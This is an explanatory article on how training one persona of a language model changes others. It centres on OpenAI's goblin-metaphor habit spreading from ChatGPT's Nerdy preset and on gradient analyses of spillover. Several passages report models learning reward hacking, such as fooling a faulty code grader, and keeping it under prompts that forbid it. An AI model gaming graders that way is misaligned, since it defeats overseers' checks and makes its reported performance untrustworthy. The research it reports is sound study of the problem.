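# Interference Between Personas Trained Into One Language Model

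## How several personas are trained into one network

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the text that comes before the answer, so the same weights will produce a different manner of speaking if that text changes. A persona is a consistent manner or character that a model shows when a given prompt or setting selects it. The default persona is the assistant character it shows when nothing selects another. Some companies offer presets, which are personas on a product's menu, and some also train the model to play them. When one network plays all of these personas, training meant for one can alter the others. Interference is any such alteration.

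### The ChatGPT menu

Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT can choose a "base style and tone" in the Personalization settings. OpenAI's help page lists Default, which is clear and neutral, and six alternatives: Professional (polished, formal), Friendly (warm, chatty), Candid (direct but encouraging), Quirky (playful, imaginative), Efficient (concise, plain) and Cynical (sarcastic, dry). *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) listed the same seven options on 20 October 2026, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record no change to them between late September and the end of October.

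OpenAI added the Professional, Candid and Quirky presets to ChatGPT when it released its GPT-5.1 models in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025). The Friendly and Efficient presets were previously called Listener and Robot, according to SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities*. An eighth preset, Nerdy, was available until OpenAI withdrew it in March 2026. Since December 2025, users have also been able to set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists separately to more, less or default, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported.

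OpenAI presents ChatGPT's personality presets as a matter of style. On its help page, it promises that a preset changes neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows. Simo, writing as OpenAI's head of applications, made the same promise about capabilities in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. OpenAI's sample answers for every preset say that ants farm fungi. The Efficient version does so in a few flat sentences, and the Cynical version adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks. Interference is one way the promise could fail, because training for sarcasm might also change the model's accuracy or caution.

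The menu works through a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before the user's message. OpenAI published part of the prompt for Nerdy, which began, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." The help page describes what the current presets do but does not give their prompts. They presumably work in the same way.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ under system prompt $c$. Choosing another preset changes $c$ but not $\theta$. The paper also distinguishes the persona a model shows from the prompt that requests it. A model may play a requested persona badly, or slip into one that nobody requested.

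### Prompting a persona and training one

A persona that exists only as a prompt can't interfere with anything, because deleting the prompt leaves the model unchanged. So why would a company train personas into the model?

The main reason to train personas into a network is stability. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from a 2026 course on how developers refine models, Lambert ranks the ways of controlling character by effect and effort. Prompting ranks lowest. It works surprisingly well, but its effect does not last. Steering, which alters the network's internal signals while it runs, ranks next, and training ranks highest. In Open Character Training, a 2025 project Lambert cites, he and his co-authors told models to break out of character and used a classifier to check which persona the answers still resembled. Personas set by a system prompt broke easily, steering gave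 inconsistent results, and trained characters kept showing their traits.

OpenAI used both a prompt and training to create the Nerdy persona, rewarding the model for answering in a suitably nerdy way. This reward happened to favour goblin metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit of using these metaphors spread to answers without that prompt.

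### One set of weights

Persona training comes in two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to imitate example answers. The trainers collect questions, obtain answers in the manner of persona $k$, and put that persona's system prompt $c_k$ in front of every question. Training then reduces the loss

$$L_k(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_k)\big],$$

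where $D_k$ is the set of examples for that persona. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. As Zhao, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an objective of this kind puts no constraint on what the model does under any other prompt.

Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with the examples. The model writes several answers of its own under $c_k$, a scoring system gives each a reward $r_k$, and training makes the high scorers likelier:

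$$L_k(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,c_k)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

A reward that only slightly favors a habit is enough to make it grow, because each round of training makes the habit more common among the answers scored in the next round.

Now let one network play $K$ personas, the default among them. The joint objective is a weighted sum, and every training step follows the weighted sum of the gradients:

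$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \nabla L_k(\theta).$$

The gradient term $-\nabla L_k$ points in the direction that would improve persona $k$ fastest, $\eta$ is the step size, and the weights $w_k$ set how much each persona contributes to the update. All personas share the same parameters $\theta$. The persona enters only through the input $c_k$, so whether a step for Quirky also changes Professional's behavior depends on how the network uses that input. If the default persona has no data in the mix, its $w_k$ is zero and no term in the sum acts to preserve its behavior. Similarly, when personas are trained in stages, an early persona gets no further correction while a later one trains.

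### What the labs disclose

The weights $w_k$ can differ greatly depending on whether they are measured in examples or in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 technical report on a reasoning model, describes training three specialist models (one for science and competitive coding, one for tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety) and then merging them by SFT on their combined answers. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but 2% of the tokens, because worked solutions in science and coding are much longer. Microsoft AI found that it had to balance the mixture by example, and that the uneven token counts did not harm helpfulness and safety in practice.

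However, that merger concerns skills. Zhao and colleagues cite the report among examples of training that targets specific personas, which is a generous reading. In the report, a persona is one type of "soft" constraint within instruction-following, such as a request to respond as a history scholar, and a reward model or an AI judge scores how well the answer complies. For everything else, Microsoft AI trains a single style, professional by default and playful only when the user asks. It also avoids a plain weighted sum for some of its rewards, so an answer that breaks safety policy gets the lowest possible reward regardless of its style.

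Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed more about how it trains character, though again only for one character. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic as saying that staff write down traits, and the model then generates questions about each trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic later confirmed that it had also used supervised training on a long document describing who Claude should be. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, but not how they are trained to behave that way. Lambert concludes that character training was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. OpenAI's account of the goblins is therefore unusually valuable, because it covers a persona that users could select in a released product and describes how training that persona affected the others.

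### Kinds of interference and how to measure them

Interference can help or harm. In negative transfer, training on one objective makes the model worse at another. Microsoft AI saw this in its last stage of training, a light round of RL for safety and style. The model's reasoning slowly deteriorated unless some science and coding problems stayed in the training mix. In helpful transfer, training on one objective makes the model better at another. Spillover is when a trait trained into one persona appears in another, whether or not the effect is wanted.

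A single training run can produce several of these effects together. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by RL on coding problems under a "Programmer" prompt, with a faulty grader that the model could fool by supplying a test that checked nothing. They then evaluated it under a prompt that forbade such cheating. The cheating spilled over to this prompt, where its rate rose from 0 to 53.6%. Accuracy under this prompt also rose, from 39.3% to 44.0%, but results varied by about that much from run to run, so this benefit is less certain.

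To study such effects systematically, researchers train a separate copy of the model under each persona's prompt, then evaluate every copy under every prompt. The results form a table with training personas as rows and evaluation personas as columns. In the invented example below, the trained habit is using a nautical metaphor, and each cell gives the percentage of answers that contain one.

| Persona in training | Professional | Friendly | Quirky | Narrowness |
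|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 2 | 10 | |
| Professional | 60 | 52 | 56 | 6 |
| Friendly | 30 | 64 | 42 | 28 |
| Quirky | 4 | 12 | 70 | 62 |

The diagonal shows how well each copy learned the habit where it was supposed to. The other cells show how far the habit travelled. Narrowness, as Zhao and colleagues define it, condenses a row into one number: the rate under the training prompt minus the average rate under the other prompts,

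$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}; s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{off}}|}\sum_{s \in S_{\text{off}}} B(s; s_{\text{tr}}),$$

where $B(s; s_{\text{tr}})$ is the rate under prompt $s$ after training under $s_{\text{tr}}$, and $S_{\text{off}}$ contains the other prompts, minus any that openly request the behaviour. For the Quirky row that gives $70 - (4+12)/2 = 62$ points, so the habit mostly stayed put. For the Professional row it gives $60 - (52+56)/2 = 6$, and the habit went nearly everywhere.

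Real figures cover a similar range. After Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and an average of 50.5% under other prompts, a narrowness of 9.6 points. With a playful-mentor prompt, narrowness was 61.9 points for mentioning goblins but only 18.5 for cheating on code, so it depends on both the prompt and the behaviour. Narrowness can also be negative, when the behaviour is more common under other prompts than under the training prompt.

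The number doesn't account for the starting rate. Quirky answers in the invented table already had a metaphor 10% of the time, so the spillover from Professional training into Quirky is 46 points, not 56. A copy that learned nothing would score close to zero, as would one whose habit spread everywhere. Rows with unequal diagonals are also hard to compare. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to show a trait, such as giving unsafe advice, in one subject area and measured it in others. Gentler settings, such as a lower learning rate or a shorter run, reduced the leak, but largely by weakening the trait in the area they trained it in. Their columns are subjects rather than personas, but a fair comparison of two methods for containing a trait still has to hold the diagonal constant.

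Choosing what to count in each cell is harder than it looks. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), two characters built on one model advised a user on giving feedback about a friend's weak novel. Their voices were unmistakably different, but their advice converged. Asked about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, they suggested nearly identical wording, though the more sceptical character also recommended keeping records before involving a manager. A test of voice would distinguish these personas much more clearly than a test of advice.

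The table comes from separate training runs, but a product's preset menu may come from a joint one. To isolate the effect of Quirky's data in a joint run, a company would have to repeat the run without that data and compare the results. Doing this for all seven ChatGPT options would take eight runs, including the original.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training one persona changes others, and each suggests a different remedy. One is that gradients conflict, so a training step that improves one persona directly worsens another. Another is that the personas share a default character, so training that changes this character changes all of them. A third is that a habit stays with its persona if training gives the network a clear enough signal of when the habit applies. The last is that personas will keep interfering with one another until each has some parameters of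 its own.

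## How a habit rewarded in ChatGPT's Nerdy persona appeared elsewhere

### From a verbal tic to a reward

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find these increases especially alarming.

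The creatures returned in greater numbers with GPT-5.4, which reached ChatGPT on 5 March 2026. This time OpenAI found a cluster in its traffic. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". If ChatGPT gave $N$ responses containing $M$ mentions in all, the rate under Nerdy divided by the rate everywhere else is

$$\frac{0.667M \,/\, 0.025N}{0.333M \,/\, 0.975N} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

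The average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response outside Nerdy. A third of the mentions still came from outside Nerdy. Some of those surely had nothing to do with the habit, since people ask ChatGPT about books with goblins in them, such as Tolkien's.

Something other than training could explain a gap that size. The Nerdy prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explained part of the quirk. People who pick a nerdy persona may also talk about fantasy games more than other users do. But mentions seemed to climb from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training the model to follow its personality prompts was amplifying the habit.

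It tested this by auditing the rewards. During RL a model answers the same task many times, and some of its answers contain a creature word while others don't. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the two groups of answers within each task. For a dataset $d$ of tasks, one way to write the comparison is

$$u_d = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[\,\bar r(x, \text{creature}) - \bar r(x, \text{no creature})\,\big],$$

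where $\bar r$ is the average reward for each group of answers to task $x$. Pairing the answers removes any difference between users, because both groups respond to the same task. A reward indifferent to goblins should give a positive $u_d$ in about half the datasets. The reward for Nerdy's personality gave a positive one in 76.2% of them, and OpenAI says that it stood out from the other reward signals.

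OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited or how large the differences were. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive, and 21 tosses of a fair coin give at least 16 heads only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely if OpenAI picked this signal out of a great many. It is less certain what raised the reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the playfulness may have raised the score rather than the word itself. Replacing only that word and scoring the answer again would settle this. The distinction hardly matters for the growth of the habit, since RL makes the whole answer more likely, including the word "goblin".

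The audit explains why Nerdy answers mentioned creatures so often, but not why other answers also mentioned them, because OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. The company therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the wider habit had probably come from Nerdy training. These similar increases are compatible with the 78-fold gap, because multiplying two rates by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

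### Two routes out of the persona

The habit could have spread directly through the weights that all the personas share, even if no other persona's training data mentioned goblins. Zhao and colleagues found that small models taught the habit under one prompt also showed it under others. They also cite a 2025 result by MacDiarmid and co-authors on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learned to reward hack through RL under one system prompt kept doing it under prompts that explicitly forbade it.

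The tic can also spread through training data. Developers often train a model on its own earlier answers, and OpenAI describes how this can create a loop. A reward for playful style raises the scores of some answers that happen to contain the tic, so the model uses it more often in its RL answers. Developers then turn some of those answers into SFT examples, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. Preference data, which marks one answer as better than another, can spread a tic in the same way.

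Suppose a Nerdy answer blames a slow database on a goblin in the index. If developers store that answer with the default prompt in place of the Nerdy one, it enters the default persona's SFT data, and the default persona is trained to imitate it, goblin included. Giving each persona its own weights would stop the habit from spreading through shared weights, but not through this data. A later model trained on the stored answers could also pick up the habit.

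OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the answers it reused. If the Nerdy prompt stayed attached, SFT would have strengthened the habit under Nerdy, and the habit would still have spread to other personas only through the shared weights. If the answers came from the default persona, that persona must have mentioned goblins before the reuse began, and the loop only made the mentions more frequent.

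### What GPT-5.5 adds

GPT-5.5 looks like the best evidence for the second route. OpenAI never launched it with Nerdy, yet it used more creature words than GPT-5.4. When OpenAI searched its SFT data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with a wider family of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

It is hard to tell how large the increase was, because OpenAI does not specify whether it is comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before or after Nerdy was withdrawn. OpenAI attributes an earlier drop in GPT-5.4's creature words to that withdrawal, and the traffic shares suggest how large the drop should have been for goblins. If every response had mentioned goblins at the rate found outside Nerdy, the total would have been $0.342M$, a fall of about 66%. To match GPT-5.4 before the withdrawal, GPT-5.5 would have had to mention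 goblins in ordinary answers nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4 did, while any increase would have put it above GPT-5.4 after the withdrawal.

The case for data reuse is also weaker than it first looks, because OpenAI can train a model on a persona it never offers to users. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblins, so its RL may well have included the same Nerdy reward. In that case, the reward could have directly produced the habit afresh. OpenAI reported "many" examples with goblins but gave neither a count nor a comparison with the data for earlier models, and any large training set will contain some goblins whatever the company rewards. The search shows that the training data contained examples that could have reinforced the habit, but nothing OpenAI published measures how much they contributed.

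OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, which the company jokingly calls "quite nerdy". That nerdiness may explain the goblins, since a habit learned under Nerdy could appear mainly in conversations that resemble Nerdy, however the habit spread. In a comment under *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post from the days when the goblins first drew wide attention, one user describes asking GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and then telling it that the goblins were welcome, after which they turned up in every other reply. This is only one person's chat, and the encouragement probably made the goblins more frequent.

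### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The same post quotes Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, as confirming the pattern in its own traffic, which carried no instruction against gremlins. The post's author did not find the pattern when testing GPT-5.5. The model said "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned a goblin when asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took this as evidence that the habit was not an accident of training on feedback, and leaned towards explaining it as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. But OpenAI later pointed to a reward as the cause.

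The tests were too small to find a rare habit. If none of ten answers contains a goblin, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 26%. If one answer in a hundred contains a goblin, a test needs about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of including one. The questions also invited the model to name a creature or talk about fantasy, whereas OpenAI describes a habit of using creature metaphors in answers about something else.

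The goblins seem to be older than the Nerdy preset, which is more awkward for OpenAI's account. OpenAI allows that they may have started before GPT-5.1. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year by the end of April 2026, but OpenAI announced selectable personalities only in August 2025, with GPT-5 (Roth, *The 6 biggest changes coming to ChatGPT*). This doesn't refute the explanation, because RL can only reward what a model already writes from time to time, so one would expect a few goblins before the reward made them common. But some of the goblins outside Nerdy may have nothing to do with the preset.

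The early sightings could also have had a cause that acted on every persona at once. Before OpenAI published its account, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of the people rating answers liked goblin imagery, and that training had exaggerated their taste. If that preference applied to all answers, it would raise the rate both with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is the pattern OpenAI took as a sign of transfer. The audit is evidence against this explanation because the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out, but OpenAI published no figures for the other rewards.

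### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy on 17 March 2026 and moved its users to the default persona. In its release notes that day, OpenAI gave simpler options and better responses as the reasons and did not mention goblins. Withdrawing a persona removes its prompt from the product but does not change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, so it would no longer reinforce the habit directly. OpenAI also filtered out examples containing creature words, which keeps the model from picking up the habit indirectly from those examples, but only for the words on the filter's list.

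These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, posted its wording on 28 April. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo noted that it appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

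In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the Codex system prompt hid GPT-5.2's habit of saying "goblin". Asked for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", the model answered "goblin" eight times out of ten without a system prompt and never with the Codex prompt. The same prompt reversed GPT-5.5's answer when it was asked whether goblins are good or bad, from "bad" ten times out of ten without the prompt to "good" ten times out of ten with it. The Codex prompt contains much more than its instruction about creatures, so that instruction may not be responsible for either result.

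A word filter can only catch words that someone has already noticed. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay about the episode, argues that people caught this habit only because it involved a single noun, which a text search can find. A persona's reward might instead change how the model formats its answers, how often it uses tools, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The essay infers that unnoticed leaks between training conditions are probably much more common than the known ones, which is plausible, but it gives no count to support this. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often any model after GPT-5.5 mentions goblins, so it is unclear how well the new rewards and the filter worked.

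### Runs that would separate the routes

OpenAI has published no training run without the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell from its evidence how many mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy persona came from Nerdy training, or how many came by each route. Four training runs could measure both, all starting from the same copy of the model, saved before any Nerdy training. They would differ only in whether RL includes the Nerdy reward and whether the SFT data includes answers from an earlier model trained with that reward. The runs without those answers would use an equal number from a model trained without the reward.

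| Run | Nerdy reward in RL | Answers from a Nerdy-trained model in SFT | What would produce goblins outside Nerdy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Earlier habits and every other cause |
| B | Yes | No | The causes in A, plus the direct route |
| C | No | Yes | The causes in A, plus data reuse |
| D | Yes | Yes | All of these, plus any effect of the two together |

Let $g_A$, $g_B$, $g_C$ and $g_D$ be the rates of creature words after each run, measured without the Nerdy prompt. The direct route contributes $g_B - g_A$, and data reuse contributes $g_C - g_A$. The two reinforce each other by $g_D - g_B - g_C + g_A$, which should be positive if OpenAI's loop is correct. If creature words became as common in run A as in the other three, the Nerdy reward would not be the cause. A fifth run could repeat C with the Nerdy prompt attached to every reused answer, to test whether reuse spreads the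 habit by dropping the prompt.

OpenAI may already have part of the answer. During training, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt. If both rates rose within a single stretch of RL, with no SFT in between, reused answers can't explain that rise. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training it tracked was of this kind. Even with such a result, only a run without the reward could rule out another cause active during the same stretch.

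All of this could be done with a short training run from a saved copy of a model, without training a new one from scratch. Anthropic has run a roughly similar experiment, though on cheating rather than personas. *RL creates split personas* reports that the company trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of real reward hacks to see what else would change. The model became strongly reward-seeking but did not develop emergent misalignment, the general malice that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes produces.

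## Why a training step for one persona moves the others

A habit such as Nerdy's goblins can spread directly through the weights that the personas share. How far a training step for one persona moves another depends on how much the two rely on the same weights. A short calculation makes this precise for a small step.

### The effect of one small step

Suppose one training step for persona A moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta u_A$. The update $u_A$ holds one number for every weight, and $\eta$ is again the step size. In plain gradient descent $u_A = -\nabla L_A(\theta)$. Now give the model a question $x$ under persona B's system prompt $c_B$, and pick any possible answer $y$. For a small step, the log-probability of that answer changes by

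$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_B) \;\approx\; \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_B) \cdot u_A .$$

The gradient on the right lists how sensitive the answer's log probability is to each weight. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies each weight's sensitivity by that weight's movement and adds up the results. Because the left side is a logarithm, an increase of 0.1 makes the answer about 10.5% more likely, whatever its starting probability.

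If the inner product is positive, the step for A makes the answer more likely under B, even though nobody trained B. This is spillover when the answer contains a trait that A is learning. If the inner product is zero, the answer's probability under B stays the same to a first approximation, either because the two personas use different weights or because changes to some weights raise the probability and changes to others lower it by the same amount. If the inner product is negative, the answer becomes less likely under B, which makes B worse if the answer was a good one.

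The approximation leaves out terms proportional to $\eta^2$, so halving the step halves the effect but quarters the error. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the same expansion in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to trace a network's predictions back to its training examples. In their test on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

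### Why the personas' answers move together

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the effect of a training step on one input on the model's output for another into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which drives the change. The second measures how far the outputs for the two inputs depend on the same weights, and so how much of the change carries over from one to the other. The third rescales the result so that the probabilities still sum to one. In Ren's digit network, a training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed how it classified a 0.

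When two personas answer the same question, the model reads different system prompts but the same question, and often much the same answer so far. Because the inputs overlap, much of a training step's effect on one persona will probably carry over to the other.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the analysis to RL and gives a reason to expect changes to spread between personas there too. Just before a language model chooses a token, it computes a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Across unrelated prompts and answers, these vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with a mean cosine of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors have a negative inner product, one part of the update raises a rewarded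 token more than any other token in every context. If the rewarded token is "goblin", that part favours "goblin" under every persona.

The rest of the update changes how the network computes its features, which can strengthen or cancel this effect. Some pairs of vectors in the Qwen model were also nearly unrelated, with a cosine as low as 0.04. The proof therefore shows that the effect of a training step tends to spread to other personas, but not how large the net effect is.

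### When two gradients conflict

The same calculation works for B's loss in place of a single answer. Write $g_A = \nabla L_A$ and $g_B = \nabla L_B$. A plain gradient step for A changes B's loss by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B = -\eta\, \|g_A\|\, \|g_B\| \cos\phi, \qquad \cos\phi = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|},$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when $\cos\phi < 0$. In that case a small step that improves A makes B worse. They add that conflict does no harm on its own, since a step along the average of the gradients still lowers the total loss.

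The cosine is the same in both directions, but the damage need not be. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, take a trial step for A and record the proportional fall in B's loss:

$$Z_{A \to B} = 1 - \frac{L_B(\text{after A's step})}{L_B(\text{before})} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B}{L_B}.$$

If B's loss is half of A's, B suffers twice the proportional harm from A's step that A suffers from B's.

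### A toy model of a verbal tic

Consider a model with a single habit, such as mentioning goblins. Let $p_k$ be the chance that an answer under persona $k$ contains the tic, and write its logit, the logarithm of the odds, as a shared term plus a term for that persona alone:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = z_k = s + d_k .$$

In this illustration, which is not fitted to any lab's data, the rate starts at 2% under Nerdy and 0.1% under the default. A training step then raises the Nerdy logit by 1.0. Plain gradient descent would produce half of that increase through the shared term $s$, because $z_{\text{Nerdy}}$ is equally sensitive to $s$ and $d_{\text{Nerdy}}$, so the default logit would rise by 0.5.

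| Part of the change in the shared term | Nerdy rate after | Default rate after | Growth under Nerdy | Growth under default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 0.100% | 2.6-fold | None |
| Half | 5.3% | 0.165% | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold |
| All | 5.3% | 0.271% | 2.6-fold | 2.7-fold |

When the whole change is shared, the tic grows by nearly the same proportion under both personas. Adding $\delta$ to a logit multiplies the odds by $e^\delta$, and for a rare event the odds are almost equal to the probability. Both rates therefore grow by a factor of about $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$, even though one started 20 times higher. OpenAI observed nearly equal relative growth, which a mostly shared change would produce, but this doesn't prove that the change was mostly shared.

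The two rates stop growing by the same factor once the tic is common. If the shared term rose by 5, the Nerdy rate would reach 75%, a 38-fold increase, and the default rate would reach 13%, a 129-fold increase. The Nerdy rate can't grow 129-fold because it can't pass 100%.

The whole change in the table's last row was shared, but measuring it in percentage points would hide the spread. Narrowness, the gap between the two rates, rises from 1.9 to 5.0 points, which makes the habit look more specific to Nerdy. For rare habits, comparing changes in the logit is safer.

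In the toy model, a habit can also spread more easily in one direction than in the other. Suppose the default has no term of its own, so that $z_{\text{default}} = s$. Raising the Nerdy logit by 1.0 still raises the default's by 0.5, but raising the default logit by 1.0 raises Nerdy's by 1.0.

### Spread without conflict

The cosine compares the gradients of two losses, so it requires training data for both personas. If the default persona has no data in the training mix, it has no gradient to counteract Nerdy's, so the shared term rises.

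Default training data may not help much either. Ren derives that SFT pushes each option's logit with a force equal to the gap between its predicted probability and its target. A default answer without the goblin tic therefore pushes the tic's logit down with a force of only 0.001, its current probability. Suppose that under Nerdy, an answer with the tic earns one point more than an answer without it. Training on expected reward then pushes the logit up with a force of $p(1-p) = 0.02 \times 0.98 \approx 0.02$, where $p$ is the tic's probability under Nerdy. That is about 20 times as strong.

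Those two pushes do conflict, but the cosine can easily miss it. Add a second shared weight that makes answers clearer, and let both losses fall as it rises, with a gradient of −0.1 each. The inner product of the full gradients is then

$$(-0.1)(-0.1) + (-0.0196)(0.001) \approx 0.01 - 0.00002 .$$

The cosine is about 0.96, close to perfect agreement, even though the tic spreads to the default persona. A real model has billions of weights, and training changes them for many reasons besides the goblin tic, so the tic could affect the cosine even less.

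Conflict and spillover therefore need different tests. The test for conflict is whether $g_A \cdot g_B$ is negative. The test for spillover of a given trait is whether $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{trait} \mid x, c_B)$ has a positive inner product with A's update. The spillover test doesn't use B's loss, but someone has to suspect the trait first.

A company can protect a behaviour by defining a loss for it. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this for general knowledge in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*. They average the gradient over 300 to 500 maths problems, factual questions and instructions, then compare the gradient of each specialist training example with this "anchor". Examples with a positive cosine improve general knowledge, those near zero leave it unchanged, and those with a negative cosine harm it. This anchor would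 probably do little to keep goblins out of the default persona, since a correct answer can mention a goblin. To protect the default persona's manner, the company would need an anchor built from examples of that manner.

Zhao and colleagues taught models to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", while penalizing them for departing from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt. The penalty reduced the rate of mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Mentions under the training prompt rose slightly in both models, so the penalty did not work by weakening the trained behavior. Mixing in the original model's default answers as SFT examples worked about as well.

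This kind of penalty creates conflict to prevent spillover. Its gradient is zero at the first step because the model has not yet departed from its original answers. The gradient opposes the goblin training only once that training starts to change the default. A conflict test on the starting weights would therefore find no conflict, with or without the penalty.

### Many steps, Adam and reinforcement learning

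Real training takes thousands of steps, and the gradients change along the way, so Pruthi and colleagues add up the inner products from saved copies of the network. Gradients from the starting weights alone can be good enough if fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) reports an error within 3.5% for a graph network whose weights had moved by up to 10%. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) found the error small enough to estimate fine-tuning results for language models with up to 34 billion parameters. A long RL run may move the weights further. The first step can mislead even in simple cases. Fifty and colleagues give examples with quadratic losses in which the task that helps most in one step is the worse one to train with overall.

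Whether a training step for A helps or harms B also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. On its first step, Adam keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose $g_A = (3, 1, 1)$ and $g_B = (1, -1, -1)$. Their inner product is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, so a plain gradient step for A helps B. Adam replaces $g_A$ with $(1, 1, 1)$, which changes the inner product to $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$, so its step for A harms B. The general formula still holds if $u_A$ is the update the optimiser actually makes.

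RL adds a complication because the model generates its own training data. In the toy model, the push from the reward is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it becomes about 2.5 times as strong when the Nerdy rate rises from 2% to 5.3%. A forecast based on answers sampled before training would miss this acceleration, as well as any tic that later reaches another persona through reused answers.

### How well gradients forecast the spread

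The closest test of the formula concerns emergent misalignment rather than personas. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) computed the first Adam step for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and took its inner product with the gradient of a score on 75 groups of unrelated questions. The score was the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. These inner products correlated with later changes in the score at 0.77 to 0.80, and the forecast held through step 375.

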